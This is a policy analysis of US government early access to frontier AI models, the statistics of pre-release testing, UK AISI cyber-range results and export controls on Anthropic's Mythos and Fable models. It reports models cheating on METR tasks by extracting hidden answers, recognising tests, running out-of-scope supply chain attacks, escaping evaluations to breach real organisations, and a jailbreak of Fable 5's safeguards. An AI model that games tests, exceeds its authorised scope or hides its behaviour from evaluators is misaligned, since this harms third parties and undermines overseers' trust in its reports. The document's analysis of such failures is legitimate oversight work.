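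Outsiders therefore have to infer how it works from the way companies release models. On September 1, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, its latest Mythos model, and gave it only to a set of American organizations. The company wrote in its launch post that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners. This looks like the joint choice of partners described in the order, though Anthropic could have made the same arrangement informally.

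In October the administration turned to incidents during training and testing. Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department between May and August. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but when the copy failed to load, it found the real form on a State Department website. The department processed none of the applications. The president's new Super Intelligence Force responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put the Pentagon's Emil Michael in charge of designing the process. According to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for handling incidents the next day.

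The government could learn about a model's behavior from incident reports before it has a copy to test. But Michael, who will design the reporting, is also one of the Pentagon's main advocates of using more AI. Someone in that position understands what information military users need, but also has a reason to keep bad news from being too disruptive.

### The request to keep models from Britain

UK AISI has had early access to American models for years, also on voluntary terms. In late September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until US agencies had tested them. *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, from the Greek outlet enikos.gr, identifies Politico's sources as a person with knowledge of the matter and a senior administration official. Business Standard's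 *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* says a British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment. The report is well supported, but every official who has spoken about the request did so anonymously, and its exact terms are not public.

An American official quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* defended the review as ordinary practice, saying that the companies are American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". The White House wanted to check the models and secure American systems before partners got them. This aim is reasonable if a model can find unpatched flaws in those systems.

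It is harder to tell whether Anthropic had already complied. Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, wrote to the chair of a House of Commons committee in September that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release but had not received Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had told the institute that nobody outside the United States had the model. UK AISI had never before missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that a White House order in September prompted Anthropic's decision. But Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on September 1, so the White House had probably made its wishes known earlier, or Anthropic had some other reason.

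When the United States tests a model first, it can easily end up being the only country that tests it before release. In the invented timetable above, UK AISI could start on April 14 and would have three weeks before the public release. If a developer released its model to everyone as soon as the 30 days were over, UK AISI would have no time to test it first. The United States would also lose the help of UK AISI, which has about eight times CAISI's budget and has found problems together with CAISI before.

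A better defense of the request might be that every extra copy of a model gives spies another chance to steal it. Geoffrey Irving, formerly UK AISI's chief scientist, told The Guardian that AI companies could not stop an adversarial country from stealing their models. If he is right, though, spies could steal the model from its developer, so keeping it from British testers protects it less than it seems to.

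The request may not have lasted long, since The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the administration had reversed it. Rozen, in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*, could not immediately get a comment from the White House, OpenAI or Anthropic, so the reversal is less well established than the request. Butcher, relaying the same report, writes that UK AISI regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. Even if every detail is correct, this access is a favor that Washington can withdraw again.

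### What the EU and other governments can get

The European Union has more legal power. Its AI Act places binding duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, with significant penalties for breaking them, according to *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, a note by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues for the law firm Skadden. Article 92 of the Act also lets the European Commission evaluate such a model and ask for access to it. This power is for investigating a provider, not for routinely previewing each new model. Levi and colleagues add that data protection authorities in the EU and Britain may expect a company to consult them before deploying a system that puts individuals at high risk. Such a consultation would mostly produce documents about the model.

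Most other governments get only the access that the US government and the developers allow. Earlier in 2026 the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. A model's faults can still harm foreign governments that have no access to it. In September Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorized access to files on a government website.

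### How voluntary the terms are

Developers can refuse to take part, and those with the most to hide will share the least. The opposite complaint is that developers can't realistically refuse. Levi and colleagues note that the order has no penalty for staying out, but that a company that does may find it harder to win government contracts, get federal cybersecurity resources early or become a trusted partner. A company with little federal business could probably accept those disadvantages, but one that wants to sell to the Pentagon might not.

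Officials have described light, occasional pressure on companies but also firmer oversight, and the two positions do not fit together very well. Axios' source defended the request to OpenAI by saying that the government had stepped in only because GPT-5.6 was as capable as Mythos, not because it was taking a heavier hand in general. By October, Scott Kupor, the vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, was saying that "we're not just going to sit around and wait" for companies to report on their own work. He suggested outside auditors, with officials able to check compliance and pursue enforcement, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports that Jay Clayton, who leads the task force, said it was considering mandatory incident reports. Both measures would be firmer than the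 June order, but so far they are only ideas.

### Staff, computing power and secrecy

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models not yet available to the public. If it did them all after the August 2024 agreements, it averaged about two a month. Its budget of $10 million a year would then allow at most about $400,000 per evaluation, including salaries, and the same budget must also cover its work on standards. This estimate is rough because some evaluations may have been brief and developers may pay to run their own models. It is still a small sum for studying a system that thousands of people will try to misuse.

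The government can draw on resources outside CAISI. Evaluators from other agencies take part, and Chris Fall, then CAISI's director, said the new agreements would help the center scale up its work. In the June order, Trump told the federal personnel office to hire more cybersecurity specialists. More importantly, the order gives a leading role in the cyber tests to the NSA, which has far more people and computers than CAISI.

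There are good reasons for some secrecy about those tests. Foreign intelligence services could learn from a published test what the NSA considers dangerous, and a developer could train its model to score just below the threshold. Developers also want the government to protect their trade secrets. But these reasons apply mainly to the questions and the threshold. The order describes the benchmarking process, but not the framework, as classified, so the White House could presumably publish the framework's rules on how long agencies keep a model, who may use it and how a developer can object.

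A trusted partner such as a bank can use early access to a covered model to fix its software before its competitors can, so being chosen is commercially valuable. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu criticizes the lack of public criteria for choosing partners and calls on NIST to write some. The administration can reply that the order is meant to strengthen critical infrastructure and that officials need room to judge who can keep a powerful model safe, but a published list of general requirements would leave them that room.

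### When the tester also wants the model

The NSA, whose job includes breaking into foreign networks, reportedly already uses Anthropic's Mythos. Under the June order, its director also sets the threshold for which models the government can see early. A low threshold would give the agency early access to more models. Nobody has shown that this incentive affected the director's choice, and outsiders can't check because the threshold is classified.

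Liu objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The order's wording is less clear. The director decides the threshold, but developers ask "the Federal Government" whether a particular model is covered, so another agency could make that second decision. Liu is probably right about what will happen in practice, because the officials who know the secret tests best will run them.

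The order is also vague about what the 30 days are for. It lets developers give the government "access" to a covered model without limiting that access to testing. If the NSA finds a serious software flaw during that time, it could send the flaw to the new clearinghouse for patching or keep it for its own operations. Trump set up the clearinghouse without requiring agencies to report everything they find. Meanwhile, companies that might have used the model to find the same flaw themselves do not yet have access to it.

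The government has a serious case for having the NSA test models despite the agency's interest in using them for espionage. Few organizations know as much about how real attacks work, and a tester without that knowledge could badly underestimate a model. The NSA also does defensive work, which gives it reason to want flaws fixed. The director must consult CISA, whose job is defense. CAISI, which doesn't need the model for espionage, can still test it under its own agreement.

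The order also gives developers some protection by making access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, insider risk and use. A developer could therefore ask for a term that limits the government's copy to testing, with logs to show that the agency complied. It is not publicly known whether the August framework contains such a term.

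## What pre-release tests can and cannot show

Even if the government uses its 30 days of early access to a model only for testing, officials cannot show that the model is free of serious faults, because a fault may appear only in response to a request that nobody made. They can far more reliably show that it has a dangerous ability, because the model has to demonstrate the ability only once.

### The arithmetic of a clean record

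If testers run a model 300 times on tasks typical of an agency's work and see no serious failure, they can be 95 percent confident that it fails seriously in less than about 1 percent of uses. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 300 runs without a failure is (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5 percent when p is just under 1 percent. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the upper bound after n runs without a failure at roughly 3/n. An agency that then used the model a million times could still see up to 10,000 serious failures.

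Lowering the bound to one failure in a million would take about 3 million clean runs. In a hard test that UK AISI reported in December 2026, a typical run with one of OpenAI's models cost $168. At that price, 3 million runs would cost about $500 million, or fifty years of CAISI's budget. Simple questions cost far less, but testers learn little from them about how a model behaves over hours of unsupervised work. The rule of three also holds only if the tests are a random sample of later uses, and an enemy who wants to confuse a military model will not choose inputs at random.

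Small samples also leave success rates uncertain. If a model completes an attack in three of ten runs, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 65 percent. Even at 7 percent, an attacker who can make 50 attempts has a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once, so the uncertainty hardly matters to them. But it matters a great deal to an agency that wants to rely on the model, which might work two times in three or only one time in fifteen.

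Ten failures in a row are weak evidence that a model cannot complete an attack. A model that succeeds one time in ten on average will fail all ten runs about 35 percent of the time.

### UK AISI's simulated break-ins

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes UK AISI's April 2026 test of Anthropic's model on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 runs and completed 22 steps on average. No model had completed all 32 steps before, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

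The simulated network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The model also failed to finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial equipment. It got stuck on the ordinary IT sections, so the failure revealed little about its skill with the equipment.

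In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a later snapshot of the same model. The newer snapshot finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones is weak evidence of improvement by itself, because two models that each succeed about 45 percent of the time would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. The Cooling Tower results are better evidence, because no model had completed it before.

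UK AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Zero Energy had stronger security controls and no planted way in. On December 1, the institute announced that two OpenAI models had broken into it, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

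| Model and simulated network | Full successes | True success rates that fit the result (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, The Last Ones, April | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint, The Last Ones, May | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Zero Energy, December | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy, December | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

The December result is strong, but a misconfigured router gave the models unintended help by letting them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The network had automated protection but no security team to respond to an attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break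 into any hardened organization. He also said they gave no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

An earlier outside test gives some support to that second caution. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reported that GPT-6 Astra averaged 59 percent on long attack scenarios, up from 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's evasion score was essentially unchanged at 52 percent.

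Zero Energy also indicates how much testing fits into 30 days. One copy of the network, running continuously, can host about 46 typical runs of GPT-6.2 Astra or 16 of the slower GPT-6 Astra in that time. Testers can run several copies at once, but they cannot design a new test like Zero Energy in a month. They will mostly be running the tests they already have, and a test that separated the best models from the rest in April may be too easy for all of them by winter.

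### When the measuring stick is too short

METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has run into the same problem. Its best-known measure is the 50 percent time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines as the time people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50 percent success rate. A one-hour horizon means that the model has an even chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person an hour, not that the model itself works for an hour.

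In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Mythos Preview had a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" and said that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. UK AISI also ran out of hard tasks. Only six tasks in its narrower set of cyber tests take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

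Testing GPT-5.6 Sol raised a different problem, because the model cheated. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup, and its estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it treated the attempts that involved cheating.

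Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks of the same length, solves 40 honestly, cheats on 30 and fails 30. Its success rate is 40 percent if testers count cheating as failure, 70 percent if they count it as success, and 57 percent if they exclude those attempts. The same behavior can therefore put the model above or below the 50 percent line, depending on how testers score cheating. There are reasons for each choice, since a model that cheated might have solved the task honestly if it had tried, but nobody saw it do so.

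The cheating is probably more useful for an agency to know about than the horizon. An analyst who asks for a report that passes an automatic check wants a good report, but GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes aimed only to pass the check. UK AISI has found cheating in all of its own cyber evaluations.

METR could study this because OpenAI gave it the final model, a version without the usual guardrails, and the model's raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. This kind of access had already helped in 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), automated review of GPT-5's reasoning caught many cases of cheating and helped establish that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. As conditions of its access to GPT-5.6 Sol, METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its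 summary before publication.

### Why scores can be too low or too high

Testers can easily underestimate a model by allowing it too few tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. UK AISI limits its narrower cyber tasks to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. Under this limit, GPT-5.5 reliably solved five of the six longest tasks. When the institute removed the limit, the model solved the sixth on every attempt. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was still improving even when it reached its limit of 100 million tokens.

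Test scores can also overstate how well a model will do in real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points to differences that METR itself acknowledges between its tasks and real ones. A computer can score all of METR's tasks automatically, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes usually have minor consequences. Military work often differs in all four ways. For instance, a computer can't automatically score an intelligence estimate, and military plans have to account for an enemy who responds. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data on how OpenAI uses its own models to argue that, between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks they can complete 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

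Pre-release tests can make a model look both less dangerous and more useful than it is. A test that caps the number of attempts understates the danger, because an attacker with a large budget can keep trying until something works. Tests built on tidy problems overstate how useful the model would be to a staff officer, who usually has a messy problem and needs the first answer to be right. An official reading a single score could therefore underestimate the model's risks and be too eager to use it.

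The model in use may also differ from the one that was tested. Mythos Preview changed between April and May while keeping its name, and UK AISI said that later iterations of a model can meaningfully change the institute's estimates without a new release. Testers often examine a copy without safeguards, while an agency may run one with its own filters, tools and instructions on a classified network. Any of these differences could make the model safer or introduce a new fault, and the original test does not cover them.

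### Models that recognize a test

Every behavioral test relies on the model acting as it would in real use. A model that recognizes a test could behave better than usual or hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Disguising a test is hard. UK AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in an isolated environment and took precautions to keep it from learning where it was. AISI reports that the agent still identified the institute by name, as well as one of its human operators.

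OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) discusses "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons in its chain of thought about how someone will grade it. Testers who read the chain of thought can catch this reasoning only if the model writes it down. More reassuringly, UK AISI researchers reported in April that four models had not reliably distinguished tests from real deployment, and that the researchers had confirmed no case of a model actively sabotaging safety research, according to a summary by Nexairi Mentis. Those models were several generations behind GPT-6 Astra, so the findings may not hold for it.

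Before GPT-6 Astra's public release, UK AISI tested the model's conduct in a simulated internet, with the filters that block cyberattacks switched off. The institute gave it a security exercise with a limited scope. In 29.2 percent of runs, the model completed a supply chain attack against software outside that scope, reaching the target through other software it relied on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent of runs and GPT-5.5 in none (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). The model often asked for permission first and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgment. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted that the reply was probably automated.

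UK AISI named simulation awareness as the main limitation. If GPT-6 Astra had noticed that it was in a simulation, its attacks might be weaker evidence of how it would treat real people. The institute also rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, but the model still occasionally completed an attack. That makes it less likely that the model simply misunderstood the rules.

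OpenAI's own test gave the opposite ranking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that when a task was difficult or impossible, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48 percent of the time and GPT-6 Astra did so 0 percent of the time. Both results can be correct, since the tests put the models in different situations. OpenAI built its test after a real incident in which a model went beyond its target, and may have fixed the behavior it was looking for without fixing related behavior elsewhere. GPT-6 Astra's true failure rate may also be above zero. By the rule of three, finding no failures in 100 cases, for instance, would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 3 percent. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

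### When tests reached the real world

The incident behind OpenAI's test happened in July 2026, when AI agents broke out of one of the company's internal cyber evaluations and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during its own evaluations, and a fourth incident followed. According to Anthropic, Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it online.

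On August 4 UK AISI reported an incident of its own, and Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) noted that a second independent tester had come forward the same day. UK AISI found 19 actions outside the test's limits in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, most in one sustained effort by a single agent, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. OpenAI explained that the institute had deliberately turned on internet access so that the agents could download tools as a human attacker would. Some of the actions targeted real people and organizations, but these failed, and the institute knew of no real harm.

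In Anthropic's incidents, the model may have behaved badly because it believed that nothing was real. This differs from the usual worry about test awareness, which is that a model will behave well because it knows people are watching. UK AISI could not tell how far Mythos 5 recognized that it was acting against real people, according to the technical report that the programmer Simon Willison quotes. An agency that tells a model it is in an exercise should probably make sure that this is true.

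GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded the limits in one of its 35 runs. At that rate, a tester who ran it ten times would have about a 75% chance of seeing no violation.

These incidents were partly ordinary security failures, and a properly isolated network would have stopped some of them. But they also suggest that neither the developers nor a specialist government institute had predicted what the models would do when a task got difficult. Anthropic had to look for further cases afterwards. It scanned a large collection of old transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is fairly reassuring, though the result depends on one of the company's models judging the conduct of its models.

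Developers can be just as unsure about what a model can do. In August OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the top level on its scale of cyber risk, so it paused some internal work and planned tests with government agencies. By September, after the model had taken control of a test computer through a browser flaw, OpenAI concluded that the model had crossed the Critical threshold. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic had introduced a 24-hour review before wider internal use of Mythos Preview, but acknowledged that the most concerning behavior emerged only later, in monitored use. Long-running work on a network was hard to test in 24 hours.

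Longer access can answer questions that a short test can't. In August Anthropic wrote that its models had not yet sped up its research enough to produce two years of progress in one. METR then spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. In November it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI, though Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure. The estimate doesn't prove that Anthropic was wrong in August. METR was also able to examine unreleased models, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported. A tester who receives one finished model for a month would not see the internal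 data, the staff interviews or the unreleased models.

### The case for testing early anyway

Supporters of early access can argue that these findings justify more of it. People found the faults because they were testing the models and keeping records. If Mythos 5 had first tried the same thing while working for an agency, staff might have taken longer to notice, and more would have been at stake. UK AISI also found that information from earlier incidents helped it assess later models, and it caught GPT-6 Astra's behavior in a simulation, where no real software was at risk.

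This reply is largely right about testing, but Hugging Face and the organizations that Anthropic's models breached had never agreed to take part. Testers have since become more careful, and UK AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access. Cutting off the internet protects outsiders but makes the test less realistic, because a real attacker can look things up and download tools.

The reply is weaker as an argument for early use. Testers expect failures and can stop a run without disrupting anyone's work, while an agency that depends on the model may be reluctant to switch it off. But testing methods work best on faults that someone has already seen. UK AISI calls finding new kinds of failure "an urgent and open technical question", so nobody can yet say what share of a new model's serious faults a month of testing would catch.

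## Models held back from the public but given to security agencies

A developer whose tests reveal a dangerous ability can keep the model from the public. It then has to explain why to customers, investors and officials, and the explanation attracts the agencies that most want that ability. If a company says it is withholding a model because the model finds unknown flaws in every major operating system, every intelligence service learns what the model can be used for. The claim is more convincing than an ordinary advertisement because the company seems to be giving up sales by making it.

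When a developer is already choosing a few trusted users for a model, a government that wants the model only needs to become one of them and doesn't have to force anyone to provide it.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and gave it only to members of a program called Project Glasswing. The company wanted the people who maintain important software to find and fix its flaws before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organizations without naming them. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits.

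There was a good case for holding the model back. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to a program's makers. TechSpot's *Anthropic's Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems in hours* mentions a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system and 271 new bugs in a version of the Firefox browser. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*, agreed with the restriction, partly because he expected similar abilities to spread soon. By early June, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to WinBuzzer's *The NSA Is Reportedly Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model For Cyberattacks* (2026), but that figure doesn't show how many had been fixed.

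Within nine days of the announcement, the White House was discussing the use of Mythos Preview in federal agencies, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). The Pentagon had been trying since February to cut Anthropic off as a supply chain risk. But Axios reported that even officials who disliked the company conceded that its tools could help national security, or harm it in the wrong hands. On April 17, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met the White House chief of staff and the Treasury secretary to discuss government use of the model.

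The White House also objected when Anthropic proposed adding about 70 companies to the program, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, which relays The Wall Street Journal. Officials were worried about security, and The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* adds that a breach of the restricted access, whose details remain unclear, had made them more anxious. They also had a concern unrelated to the model's dangers. They thought Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors and feared that extra users would limit the government's own access.

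On June 2 Anthropic expanded the program anyway, adding about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries. eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners* puts the new total at roughly 200. The expansion followed weeks of work with the government and others, so officials may have withdrawn their objection. No one has publicly explained what changed.

### What the NSA reportedly did with the model

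Axios' *Scoop* (2026) was first to report, on April 19, that the NSA was using Mythos Preview. It cited two unnamed sources, one of whom said that other parts of the Defense Department were using the model too. The sources did not make clear how the NSA was using it. Most other organizations with access were scanning their own systems for weaknesses. Anthropic and the Pentagon declined to comment. Reuters repeated the report in *National Security Agency is using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026) but could not immediately verify it.

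CISA did not have the model at the time, Axios reported two days later, though Anthropic had briefed it on what Mythos could do. CAISI was reportedly testing the model. The Trump administration had spent a year cutting CISA's capacity, but it is unclear whether that slowed the agency down. An agency that attacks foreign networks as well as defending American ones got the model before CISA, which only defends.

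In early June the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had placed about six engineers inside the NSA to help it use Mythos for offensive operations, according to a summary in Paganini (2026), *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos*. Two people familiar with the arrangement said that the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran. According to TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, the agency had first examined its own systems, then looked for vulnerabilities in Microsoft's, and was now exploring offensive use.

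The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* states that the NSA is using the model for offensive operations, while TechRepublic writes only that the agency has begun to explore doing so. Both rely on the same Financial Times story, and both note uncertainty about live operations. The Financial Times story is decent evidence that Anthropic's staff helped prepare the model for offensive work, but it is much weaker evidence that Mythos has broken into a foreign network. Neither Anthropic nor the NSA has publicly confirmed the arrangement.

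If the report is right, Anthropic did not necessarily break its own rules. In its dispute with the Pentagon, the company wanted to rule out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and spying on a foreign government's computers is neither. The Decoder also reports that the work for the NSA was exempt from the Pentagon's ban. But the arrangement does not fit Anthropic's presentation of Glasswing as a program to help defenders. Someone who read the April announcement would have had little reason to expect company engineers at an intelligence agency two months later.

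### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9 Anthropic released two new versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was for everyone, and Claude Mythos 5 was for organizations that Anthropic had already approved for Mythos Preview, Quartz (2026) reported. Fable 5 has extra safeguards, mainly classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look like hacking. Blocked requests go to an older, weaker model instead.

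Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a license before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Gizmodo reports that the company had less than 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone. A US official confirmed that Commerce had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

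The NSA was among the users who lost access. In Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, one person familiar with the matter said that some analysts had learned on a Friday that they would lose the model, and another said that the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under prior arrangements. An unnamed official separately told The Economist's defense editor that the NSA's red teams, which try to break into the agency's own networks to find weaknesses, had lost Mythos because their authority to use it came through Glasswing.

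There is no public evidence that the White House meant to take the model away from the NSA. The order targeted foreigners, but American analysts also lost Mythos 5 because Anthropic could comply only by shutting down the service they shared with everyone else. The agency's access depended on a private program that another part of the government could interrupt in an afternoon.

### What prompted the order

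The letter did not specify a security concern. That evening, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company understood that officials had heard of a "jailbreak", a way to get around a model's safeguards. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later identified the source as a report by researchers at Amazon. They had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

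Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code. The company concluded that the technique had unlocked routine defensive skills, not the abilities that made Mythos special. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. But according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, reviewed the research and agreed, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

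The government's fullest public defense came in July from Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls. S&P Global (2026) reports that a member of Congress asked him whether Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House beforehand. Kessler would not confirm or deny this. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When pressed on who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI.

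That answer is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI may have changed its mind after looking more closely, or it may have thought that the safeguards were strong but the model was so capable that any gap in them was too dangerous. Outsiders cannot rule out either explanation because the evaluation Kessler referred to is not public.

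One of two other explanations circulating at the time was that officials feared a China-linked group would reach Mythos through the jailbreak. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* notes that this claim rests on anonymous sources. If true, it would explain the hurry better than Amazon's findings do.

The other explanation begins with an account that Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, relayed from the NSA's director on June 11, the day before the order. In Warner's telling, Mythos had gotten into nearly all of the agency's classified systems within hours. TechSpot describes this as the most cited explanation for the government's haste. But according to the official who spoke to The Economist's defense editor, Warner had misunderstood a remark about a controlled test of internal networks. Such a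 test could still have alarmed officials, but they would have learned about Mythos from it, not about whether Fable 5's safeguards worked. Nobody has produced evidence that links the test to the order.

The Amazon report is therefore the best-supported explanation for what triggered the restriction. It is unclear why officials responded to a narrow bypass, which other models made unnecessary, with a worldwide restriction.

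### The disputed legal basis

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it now needs a license for a certain kind of transaction. This is fast because the department doesn't have to write a general rule or ask for public comment.

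Before Bloomberg published the letter on June 16, Lawfare thought the order had an "at least facially plausible" legal framework. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the text and finds two main problems.

The first concerns the rule that Commerce cited, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, which covers military-intelligence uses by parties from a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. But the order applied its license requirement to almost every foreigner, including civilians in countries such as Canada. Lutnick did not say which military-intelligence uses he meant. He also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, which fits the situation better.

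The second problem is whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. Under the rules, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States has made a "deemed export" to that person's country. Handing over the model's weights would probably qualify. But a Fable 5 user gets answers to questions and never sees the weights. The Commerce Department wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology alone is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

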